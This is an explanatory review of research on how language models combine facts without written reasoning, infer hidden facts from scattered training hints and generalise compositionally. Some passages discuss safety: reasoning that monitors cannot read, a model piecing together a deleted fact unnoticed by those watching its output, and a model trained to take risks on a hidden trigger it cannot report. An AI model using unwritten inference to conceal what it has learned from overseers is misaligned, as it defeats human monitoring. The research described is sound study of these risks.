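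For some of the people, the exposed group, the training text also contained composed statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The rest, the held-out group, appeared only in plain biographies. Each person's friends and enemies came from that person's own group, so nobody in the held-out group appeared in a composed statement, even as the unnamed bridge. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters.

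| Extra training text about the exposed group | Two hops, exposed | One hop, held-out | Two hops, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as database-style records | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Composed sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Composed sentences that leave it out | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both, as sentences and as records | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for the held-out group stayed at chance under all nine kinds of extra text. For the exposed group, accuracy improved only with text that, like the test questions, left the friend unnamed. Sentences that named the friend did not help by themselves.

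The model may have reached 76% partly by recalling combinations it had already seen, because the composed statements also covered the exposed people in the test. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. A model with 774 million parameters did no better on the held-out group, and a Llama-style design showed the same pattern.

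Some small models learn a more general method. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues reported that transformers could learn two-hop reasoning through grokking, in which a model starts to handle new cases long after it has fitted its training examples. Zhang and colleagues, whose eight-layer model appeared in the previous section, used the same design. Their training set had 273,600 two-hop questions, about seven for every fact that could be combined. The model soon answered the training questions almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new questions began to rise only much later and eventually reached 100%.

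To find out what changed in the meantime, Zhang and colleagues took the vector for the bridge in a two-hop question and replaced it with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong, which suggests that the network represented the entity differently in each context. Later, the swap usually left the answer unchanged, and this happened more often as accuracy on new questions rose. The network had come to represent each entity the same way across facts, so the result of one fact could serve as the input to another. It still could not use held-back facts as second hops, the weakness described in the previous section.

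The number of practice questions a model needs rises quickly as the chain of facts gets longer. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text contained all the individual facts and a sample of the possible multi-hop questions. They enlarged the sample until accuracy on new questions passed 80%.

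| Hops | Possible questions | Questions in the training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

When the number of three-hop training questions rose from 100,000 to 200,000, accuracy rose from 4.9% to 94.6%. In a smaller invented world, three hops took 5 times as many questions as two, and four hops took 20 times as many. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, although they tested only three lengths of chain. For longer chains, the models needed to train on a smaller share of the possible questions, so they were generalising to more unseen combinations even as they needed more examples.

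A further experiment traced the growth in required training data to the number of ways relations can follow one another, rather than to the length of the chain itself. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples, although every question still required four facts. Teaching shorter chains before longer ones reduced the data required, but the requirement still grew with chain length. Longer chains also needed more layers, because the network looked up the bridges one after another, from lower layers to higher ones.

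### Large models in 2026

Ordinary text contains few four-hop questions that leave out the intermediate steps, so the results from small models suggest that general-purpose models should rarely manage more than two hops. Large models have recently done better. A test from January 2026 combined familiar facts that seldom appear together. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding technetium's atomic number to 1900. Models had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5% because the questions had so many possible answers.

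| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model scored clearly above chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question as filler, for the same purpose as the dots in the previous section. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%.

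Many bridges in these questions are years or other numbers, and the best models of 2024 scored only about 6% on SOCRATES questions with year bridges. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the newer models clearly aren't limited to easy bridges such as countries. However, the tester did not search for questions and answers that share a document, and relied on unusual pairings to prevent shortcuts. Users cannot switch off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so the tester counted any response with reported reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

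In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and an informal test soon compared it with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tester wrote 24 prompts, told both models to answer immediately and ran each prompt at least 20 times per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any run. Four of the prompts, shown in the rows below, form a series in which each prompt adds a step to the one before. The steps lead to a capital city, then to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number.

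| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The tester estimated Astra's limit at four to five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two to three. These are rough impressions from a few hand-written prompts, some of them spelling puzzles, and the tester did not calculate margins of error. A model might also skip a step, such as by going straight from Ulm to the Danube's last capital. But the tester wrote many of the questions for this test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training, and it did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

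### How long a task fits without written steps?

Counting hops works only for questions that divide neatly into facts. A broader measure, the no-chain-of-thought time horizon, uses the time people need for a task. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and their co-authors tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and puzzles. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning and fitted a curve of the form

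p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + b))

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 50%, or e^(−b/a).

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every 373 days (95% interval: 167 to 691 days). Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many of the tasks. The tasks also include some factual recall, so the horizon is only an indirect measure of how well a model combines facts.

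Ward and colleagues' trend pointed to a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of Astra on most of the same tasks in September 2026 and gives a likely horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. That range depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail much longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, which left the fitted curve so flat that small changes moved its 50% point a long way. The analysts therefore added ten hypothetical task sets, with tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and counted them all as failures. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19. Leaving out the sets Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes.

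The raw scores do not depend on that assumption. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 task sets. It scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with GPT-5.5's 39%, and 100% on a multi-hop lookup task, compared with GPT-5.5's 63%. The lookup task included questions with ten hops, far beyond Astra's limit on the hand-written questions. The analysts class this task as abstract reasoning, so it may depend less on recalling facts. They also gave Astra a different instruction from the earlier models, which may account for a little of the improvement.

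### Looped transformers

Astra's tester suspected that its design was responsible. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding weights. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues tried, described in the previous section, works this way. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs 22 layers twice, so it does the computation of 44 layers while storing the weights of 22.

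The tester hypothesizes that looping gives the network several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. The network can also carry back a whole vector, which holds much more information than the single token a model passes on when it writes a step down. Raschka describes an experiment that fits part of this account. When researchers ran layers repeatedly without adding parameters, the model could store about as much information as before, but it got better at multi-step mathematics problems.

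Nobody outside OpenAI has established that Astra is looped. The idea comes from press reports that it uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the fear that looping would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that Astra's depth of computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Either running the layers twice or having twice as many ordinary layers would fit that statement. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

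### Why do the results conflict?

GPT-4o could not work out where Russ's spouse was born, while Astra can often follow a chain of five or six steps. The studies differ in several ways, but some of the possible explanations can be separated.

A model can join facts without having seen them in the same document. In OLMo's 13 successes and Llama 3's answers about Nadia, the subject and the answer had never appeared together. Proximity does help, even between separate articles. Developers usually pack several documents into each training sequence. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) packed related Wikipedia articles together, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on one set of multi-hop questions rose from 57% to as much as 69%. The benefit depended on letting attention cross between articles. Their models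 wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, so the gain may come from better recall rather than better joining in a single pass.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them a very simple two-hop problem. The prompt stated three people's birth years, said which three other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those three. Guessing among the years would score 33%. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Failures in models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as Karmim and colleagues', may therefore be weak evidence about much larger ones. But GPT-4o, a far larger model, still failed to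 join two invented facts, so size was not enough there. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, developers changed the training data and methods as well as the models, so we cannot credit the improvement on natural facts to size alone.

Whether a model has practiced using a fact as a second hop explains more of the pattern. In the questions about Nadia, the invented fact always came first and a familiar fact about a real thing came second. Zhang and colleagues' small model succeeded with the same arrangement, a new fact followed by one it had already used in combination. Russ's chain ended with a new fact that had never served as a second hop, and models in both studies failed in that arrangement. Balesni and colleagues were surprised that mixing real and invented facts worked and did not explain it, but they do suggest why two invented facts fail. A network learns to produce "Hay" as the answer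 to one question and to read "Hay" as the subject of another, and the internal form it uses for the answer may not work for looking up the next fact.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this idea. In their ordinary transformer, the vector for a bridge entity in a two-hop question had almost no similarity to the vector the network formed when it read the same entity as input (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). In their looped version, the cosine was 0.81. None of these studies ran the reverse experiment, which would test the explanation in a large model. In that experiment, a familiar fact would lead to a real person or place, and an invented fact about that person or place would give the answer. If practice with the second hop is what matters, models should fail these questions even though they succeeded on the ones about Nadia.

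Seeing a well-known fact often in training may not give a model practice at combining it with other facts. On a selection of better-known facts from the January 2026 test, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. To test this, researchers would need to count how often training text uses a fact to reach another conclusion, not just how often the fact appears.

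The looped transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained showed that architecture has a clear effect in small models. A Llama-style version benefited less, reaching 54% when both hops were held-back facts, compared with 84% for the original design. Looping can therefore replace some of the practice that an ordinary transformer needs. Whether it did so in Astra is unknown, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model without loops.

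## Can scattered hints add up to something no document says?

In the two-hop questions, each fact the model needed, such as Russ's marriage or Hay's birthplace, appeared in a training document. In other cases, each document gives only a hint. If thousands of documents each give one rough distance between an unnamed city and a known one, no single document identifies the city, but together they do. Inductive out-of-context reasoning means reaching a conclusion from evidence spread across many training documents, none of which appears in the prompt.

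Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, define this ability in terms of a hidden fact z. They generate training documents that depend on z without stating it, then ask questions that look nothing like those documents and that a model can answer well only if it has learned z. In their best-known experiment, z is "City 50337 is Paris". Each training document gives a distance or compass direction between City 50337 and another city, and one of the questions asks what people in City 50337 commonly eat.

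A chain of two facts breaks if either fact is missing, whereas losing one distance out of several thousand makes no difference. The facts in a chain can also guarantee the conclusion, while noisy hints only make it more probable. The two kinds of reasoning may happen at different times. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) assumes that a model combines two facts while it produces the answer, but suggests that some inductive reasoning takes place during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

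### How a few distances identify a city

Suppose three documents place an unnamed city 5,700 km from New York, 2,600 km from Moscow and 3,200 km from Cairo. Each figure may be wrong by up to 250 km. The table lists the approximate true distances for four candidate cities.

| Candidate | To New York (hint: 5,700 km) | To Moscow (hint: 2,600 km) | To Cairo (hint: 3,200 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5,840 | 2,490 | 3,210 |
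| London | 5,570 | 2,500 | 3,510 |
| Madrid | 5,770 | 3,440 | 3,350 |
| Lima | 5,870 | 12,640 | 12,420 |

The New York hint fits all four cities, and fits Madrid best. The Moscow hint fits only Paris and London, and the Cairo hint fits only Paris and Madrid, so Paris is the only city that fits all three.

The general rule for weighing such evidence is

P(city | hints) ∝ P(city) × P(hint₁ | city) × P(hint₂ | city) × … × P(hintₙ | city)

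where P(city) is how probable the city was before any hints, and P(hint | city) is how probable a hint would be if that city were the right one. The rule assumes that the errors in the hints are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so weak hints add up much as cues do within a single pass.

Orléans, about 110 km south of Paris, also fits all three hints. Telling the two cities apart takes many more distances, so that the errors average out. If each error is equally likely to be anything up to 200 km in either direction, the average of 100 errors is typically off by about 12 km. A perfect reasoner with thousands of hints could therefore tell Paris from Orléans, though a language model might not be able to.

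### The unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They replaced the names of these five with codes such as "City 50337". The model saw about 5,000 examples per place, with errors of up to 200 km added to the distances. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not copy the location of a near neighbour. In each prompt, the researchers told the model that the codes stood for real cities, which makes the task easier than discovering the pattern unaided.

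The fine-tuned models correctly named the city behind a code 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning or any distances in the prompt. They also gave the correct local food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing, when the four wrong options came from nearby countries. The fine-tuning data never mentioned food, so the models had to use what they already knew about the city or its country.

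A model might say "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To check this, the researchers measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about the other codes. A model that had learned the five cities but not which code belonged to which city would score 20%. The models also picked the right city from a list of large cities in the same country, so they had learned more than a rough region.

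In another comparison, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning, up to 200 of the most informative examples in its prompt. It did no better than its baseline. The comparison is unequal because fine-tuning used far more examples, but going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. The researchers infer that the fine-tuned models had probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the city when asked.

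The choice of famous cities mattered. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but struggled to tell Paris from a small French city. In terms of the formula, the model's initial preference for well-known places outweighed evidence that should have overcome it.

### Coins and functions

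Coin flips are a purer test of accumulation, because each one carries so little information. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. A head is 8/7 times as likely from the 80% coin, and a tail is 2/3 times as likely. After 80 heads and 20 tails, the odds in favour of the 80% coin are

(8/7)⁸⁰ × (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 13 to 1

Treutlein and colleagues calculate that choosing correctly nine times out of ten requires at least 122 flips. They gave each model 1,500 documents for each of four coins, with one flip per document.

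When asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model favoured 80%, including those trained on a 70% coin. But the models trained on an 80% coin favoured it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a model had been trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4. The models had therefore accumulated the evidence, but their answers did not reflect it accurately. GPT-3.5 also failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did this well.

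For the function task, the researchers gave 19 arithmetic functions meaningless names such as "rkadzu" and trained GPT-3.5 on documents that each showed one input and its output. The model could then write a correct definition of most of the simple functions and work backwards from an output to an input. The researchers used larger constants in a separate run, in case the model was relying on familiar examples. The model still learned functions such as x + 883.

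The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. The researchers suggest several causes, including chance, but do not settle on one. The model did worse on functions that both multiply and add, such as −5x + 3. When it had to apply one inferred function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, although it had been trained to do this with other functions. Chaining two inferred relations was thus about as hard as chaining the two invented facts in the previous section.

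In most of these tasks, the model can associate what it learns with a code name. Treutlein and colleagues tested a harder version without names, in which each document used one of two functions without identifying it. The models had to pick both functions from a list of five. They did poorly, though better than the baseline, so a name helps but is not essential.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. On three of them, it was better at answering questions about the underlying pattern but no better at predicting new examples like those in the training data. Learning to predict the data is therefore not enough to be able to state the pattern. Larger models did not always do better, however. On a puzzle about hidden binary variables, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stated the values more reliably than the 70-billion-parameter version.

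### From behaviour to explanation

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation. A wet lawn suggests rain, unless the day is dry and there is a sprinkler nearby. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations appear only in its training data.

Researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 descriptions of each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. They then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of the patterns, and asked the model for its name.

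GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so the replies account for only part of the 84%. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowel-initial words made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Imran and colleagues note that "Pangolin" takes fewer tokens to write than the other names, but this doesn't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more reliably.

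A second experiment gave somewhat better support for Axolotl. The researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more vowel-initial words. A version first trained on the descriptions of the chatbots took four stages to reach 50% vowel-initial words, while a version without that training took seven. The descriptions had made the matching behaviour easier to learn. The model also began to call itself Axolotl more often, but this faded as training continued, possibly because the model was forgetting the descriptions.

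### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century voice

In December 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called weird generalization. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The model then took on a nineteenth-century persona in answers unrelated to birds.

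One outdated name could be a slip or a regional habit, but two hundred suggest that the speaker belongs to an earlier period. The names support that conclusion less firmly than the distances support Paris, because a modern historian of ornithology might give the same list. The model had learned what kind of speaker would give such answers, and it kept answering like that speaker when the subject changed.

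The effect depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues found it much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues confirmed this in November 2026 with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, which answered in a nineteenth-century persona at most 10% of the time after training on the old names alone. Larger models could still show a strong effect, but training on outdated names doesn't produce one in every model.

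Models can sometimes describe a pattern in their own behaviour as well as follow it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another experiment by Betley's group, in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could output "The code I write is insecure".

### One added vector

The change inside the network that produces these results may be simple, even though the results look like elaborate reasoning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what fine-tuning did to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In one task, they trained the model to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling the options as risky or safe. The fine-tuned model could then identify itself as risky or safe.

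The researchers used a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, here in a single layer. These extra weights could in principle change the network's running vector differently for every text. To see whether they did, Wang and colleagues measured the change at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The changes nearly all lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had done little more than replace the running vector h with

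h + v

where v points in the same direction whatever the text is about. The researchers then discarded the extra weights and trained a single vector v from scratch. On the risk, city and function tasks, adding this vector worked as well as the extra weights or better.

In their explanation, the original model already represents the concept internally, and many of its abilities use that representation. Fine-tuning produces a vector that activates the concept, which makes everything the model has learned about it available at once. In one model trained to avoid risk, the vector extracted from the extra weights raised the scores of words meaning "cautious", "lowering" and "reduction" in several languages.

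This explains why narrow training can have broad effects. A model that has linked City 50337 to Paris needs no further training to answer questions about French food, because it has already learned how Paris relates to French food. It also suggests, as Evans does, that most of the inference happens during training. Each example pushes v slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pushes caused by random errors largely cancel, while those that favour the right city accumulate. On this view, the model does not weigh any distances when it answers.

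The word "constant" fits some tasks better than others. For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, which resembles giving a new word a meaning more than pushing the whole model towards a concept. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues use a related method in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They train only the vectors of new names, on statements such as a < b and b < c, and then test comparisons that were not in the training data, such as a < c. Performance varied with task complexity.

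Other findings fit the account less well. The vector usually did not resemble the difference between the network's activity for "London" and for the code name, though it should have if training had simply found the model's existing concept of London. Repeating the training from a different random start gave a noticeably different vector. The vector for Tokyo raised the scores of unrelated word fragments. Several different vectors may have the same effect on later layers, but Wang and colleagues did not establish how.

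They also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding the same vector every time was enough for this, because the rest of the network responded differently when the trigger was present. But the model could not report that it had a trigger, and neither could the version with extra weights. The experiment therefore does not show whether a single vector is too simple to give the model knowledge of its trigger or Gemma could not learn to report it by either method.

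Even where the account holds, the model did more than recall a fact. No document stated the link between City 50337 and Paris, and the model combined that new link with older ones to answer the question about food. The account does limit what the experiments show about new concepts, because the models already knew about Paris and caution. The function x + 883 is more interesting because the model may never have seen it defined, although it knew about addition and the number 883.

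### Removing a fact from the training data

Treutlein and colleagues ran their experiment because they worried that a model could piece together a dangerous fact from hints in its training text, even if a developer had deleted every passage that stated it. In the experiment, no document said that City 50337 was Paris, and none of the distances would have looked worth deleting. The model can also use what it has inferred without writing it down, so people who monitor its output might not notice what it has learned.

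The experiment falls well short of showing this for a real secret. The models trained on thousands of uniform documents about a single kind of fact, whereas hints in ordinary text are scattered among irrelevant material. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that a dangerous case would require. Wang and colleagues' account gives another reason for caution, because deleting the name behind a code leaves the model's concept of Paris intact, and training can connect the code to it. If a developer removed a whole subject, the model might have no such concept and would have to build one from parts, as it may have done with x + 883.

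A model that can reason in writing may get more out of the text that remains. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) compared two ways of helping models use facts that their training data implied. One added rephrased versions of the data, and the other trained models to reason in writing about what they had learned. On a separate set of facts that had received neither treatment, rephrasing brought no measurable benefit, while the models trained to reason did about as well as before.

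Reading the data beforehand offers limited protection. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Machine learning researchers who read samples of ordinary-looking training data correctly predicted its effect on a model's behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

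## Why does the ability to combine grow with scale?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks make poor models of the mind because they learn associations and cannot systematically combine what they know. People who learn a new verb, say "to dax", immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax", but a network that learns the verb may not. Many of the small models in the previous sections failed this way, yet the best models of 2026 combine far more than those of 2023. Developers have meanwhile made models larger and increased the amount and variety of their training text, and these changes may not all matter equally.

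### Learning to jump twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the objection into a test called SCAN. They trained recurrent networks, the leading design for language before transformers, to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. A small grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, so a network that learned the grammar could translate every one.

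The results depended on which commands the researchers held back. When they held back a random fifth, the best network got 99.8% of them right. Even a network trained on only 4% of the commands, or about 840, scored about 93%. But when they trained on commands that take up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%. Giving that network the correct number of actions raised its score to only 60.2%.

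A third version came closest to the "dax" example. The training commands included "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in every kind of command. The networks then did very poorly at carrying out commands such as "jump twice", according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a later study of how networks combine what they learn.

The random split is easier because the parts of a held-back command nearly always appear in other training commands, so the network can recombine familiar parts. "Jump twice" requires the network to treat "jump" like the other verbs after seeing it only on its own. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to SCAN, argued that the test does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

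Lake and Baroni, who designed SCAN, gave the most direct answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a network on a constantly changing stream of small tasks that all required combination, and they report that it reached human-like systematicity. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many tasks could infer rules from a few examples and apply them to pairings of colours and animals that the examples left out. Neural networks can therefore combine systematically, at least in small artificial worlds, if their training rewards it.

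### Size or variety?

Nobody designs ordinary training text to teach combination, so the improvement in language models needs another explanation. Some kinds of combination are also much harder for transformers than others. In COGS, a test of converting sentences into logical formulas, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Small transformers handle this fairly well. They do much worse when a whole type of phrase changes position, as when the training sentences include "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and the test includes "The pizza in the oven burned".

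In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trace the difference to the training data. COGS contains many nouns but few ways of building a noun phrase, so a model sees much evidence that nouns can change places but very little that longer phrases can. Adding new kinds of noun phrase improved performance on the phrase test. The researchers also generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN and found that variety helped as much with new structures as with new words.

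Some researchers call the phrase test unfair because the training sentences do not determine how to interpret a longer phrase in its new position. Moisio and colleagues reject this objection as too strict. Both sides can accept that pretrained language models, whose pretraining data includes such sentences, have no trouble with the test.

Increasing size alone has helped less in small models. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, found no significant improvement on new combinations when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters with the same number of training examples. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that adding more images alone was not enough either. Accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on unseen combinations of concepts. It improved when the researchers kept the dataset the same size but showed the models a wider range of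 concepts or more of the possible combinations.

The evidence from language is more mixed. In *-CFQ* (2020), which used questions about a database, new combinations remained difficult at every training set size, but more data kept reducing the errors. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 comparison by Qiu and colleagues in which larger models generally did no better than smaller ones after fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

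A larger collection of ordinary text usually contains more kinds of sentence and more combinations of ideas, so developers tend to add variety whenever they add data. The experiments with fixed datasets suggest that variety accounts for much of the benefit. But they involve models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and cannot show how much model size contributes once the training text is varied.

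### From lower loss to larger combinations

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for why combination should improve with scale. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It predicts a model's loss on new text from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training text:

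L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

No model can get its loss below 1.61, because most texts could have continued in several ways. Any loss above that is excess entropy, which a better model could remove. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a total loss of 2.05, of which 0.44 is excess. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the total falls by only 11%, to 1.83, but the excess falls by half, to 0.22.

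Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings add to this excess. They use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has one bit of excess entropy about who feared violence.

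The theory represents language as a graph, with skills on one side and short texts on the other. Links connect each text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. Winograd's sentence would be linked to interpreting pronouns, understanding "because" and knowing what councils do. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about the texts linked to that skill.

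Two assumptions connect this graph to the scaling law. First, each text requires a random selection of skills. Second, a model's average loss on the questions closely tracks its excess entropy. Under these assumptions, halving the excess entropy roughly halves the share of texts on which the model might make a serious mistake.

A model with a low overall failure rate could still fail completely on some skills, but the random mixing of skills in texts limits how many. Suppose each text requires eight skills. A model that failed every text involving any of a particular 10% of skills would fail 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of all texts. If it fails only 10% of texts, its failures must be spread more thinly or affect far fewer skills.

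Arora and Goyal make this precise. Let θ be the share of texts the model fails and m the number of skills each text requires. Take the fraction α of skills with the most failures, and let x be their share of all the links from failed texts. In a large random graph, x almost certainly satisfies

x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)) ≤ H(θ) / (mθ)

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). The left side grows as the failures concentrate on the worst-off skills, so the inequality limits that concentration. For m = 8, θ = 10% and α = 20%, x can be at most 61%. At least 80% of skills then have a failure rate of 31% or less. This is a worst case, since evenly spread failures would give every skill a rate of 10%.

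Corollary 13 of the theory extends the guarantee to a k-tuple of skills, meaning a set of k skills that a single text requires together. For pairs, the argument goes as follows:

1. Tenfold scaling halves the excess entropy, and the share of failed texts falls from 10% to 5%.
2. Join the texts at random in twos, and count a joined text as failed if either half fails. At most 10% of the joined texts fail.
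3. The eight skills in each original text form four separate pairs. A joined text therefore contains eight random pairs, just as an original text contained eight random skills.
4. Pairs now meet the same conditions that single skills met before scaling. At least 80% of pairs therefore have a failure rate of 31% or less.

After a second tenfold scaling, the same guarantee holds for sets of four skills, and after a third scaling, it holds for sets of eight. In general, dividing the excess entropy by k gives sets of k skills the guarantee that single skills had before. The limit on the failure rate of single skills also keeps falling, from 31% to about 16% after the first tenfold scaling.

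The number of combinations grows much faster than any training set. With 10,000 skills, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sets of eight. In Arora and Goyal's example, a model becomes good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most sets of eight, although its training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

This result depends heavily on the scaling law. New text contains skill combinations that the model has not seen, so the model can achieve a low loss on it only by handling most of them. The law predicts that the loss will keep falling with scale, and the theory derives what this implies for combinations. The theory does not explain how training produces a network that can handle them, and Arora and Goyal acknowledge that they sidestep this question.

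Random mixing is also a strong assumption. Legal reasoning usually appears with legal vocabulary and seldom with knitting instructions. A model could therefore handle rare combinations badly without raising its average loss much. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as science and news, but they assume random mixing within each cluster. Their guarantee applies only to text like the training text, and to combinations no larger than those a single text uses. Even within those limits, a model can fail on some skills and some combinations.

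### Writing with several skills at once

The theory concerns reading, but a harder test is to make a model write a text that uses chosen skills. For *SKILL-MIX* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, listed 101 skills with entries or listings on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. For each test, they picked k skills and one topic at random and asked for a text on that topic that used all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

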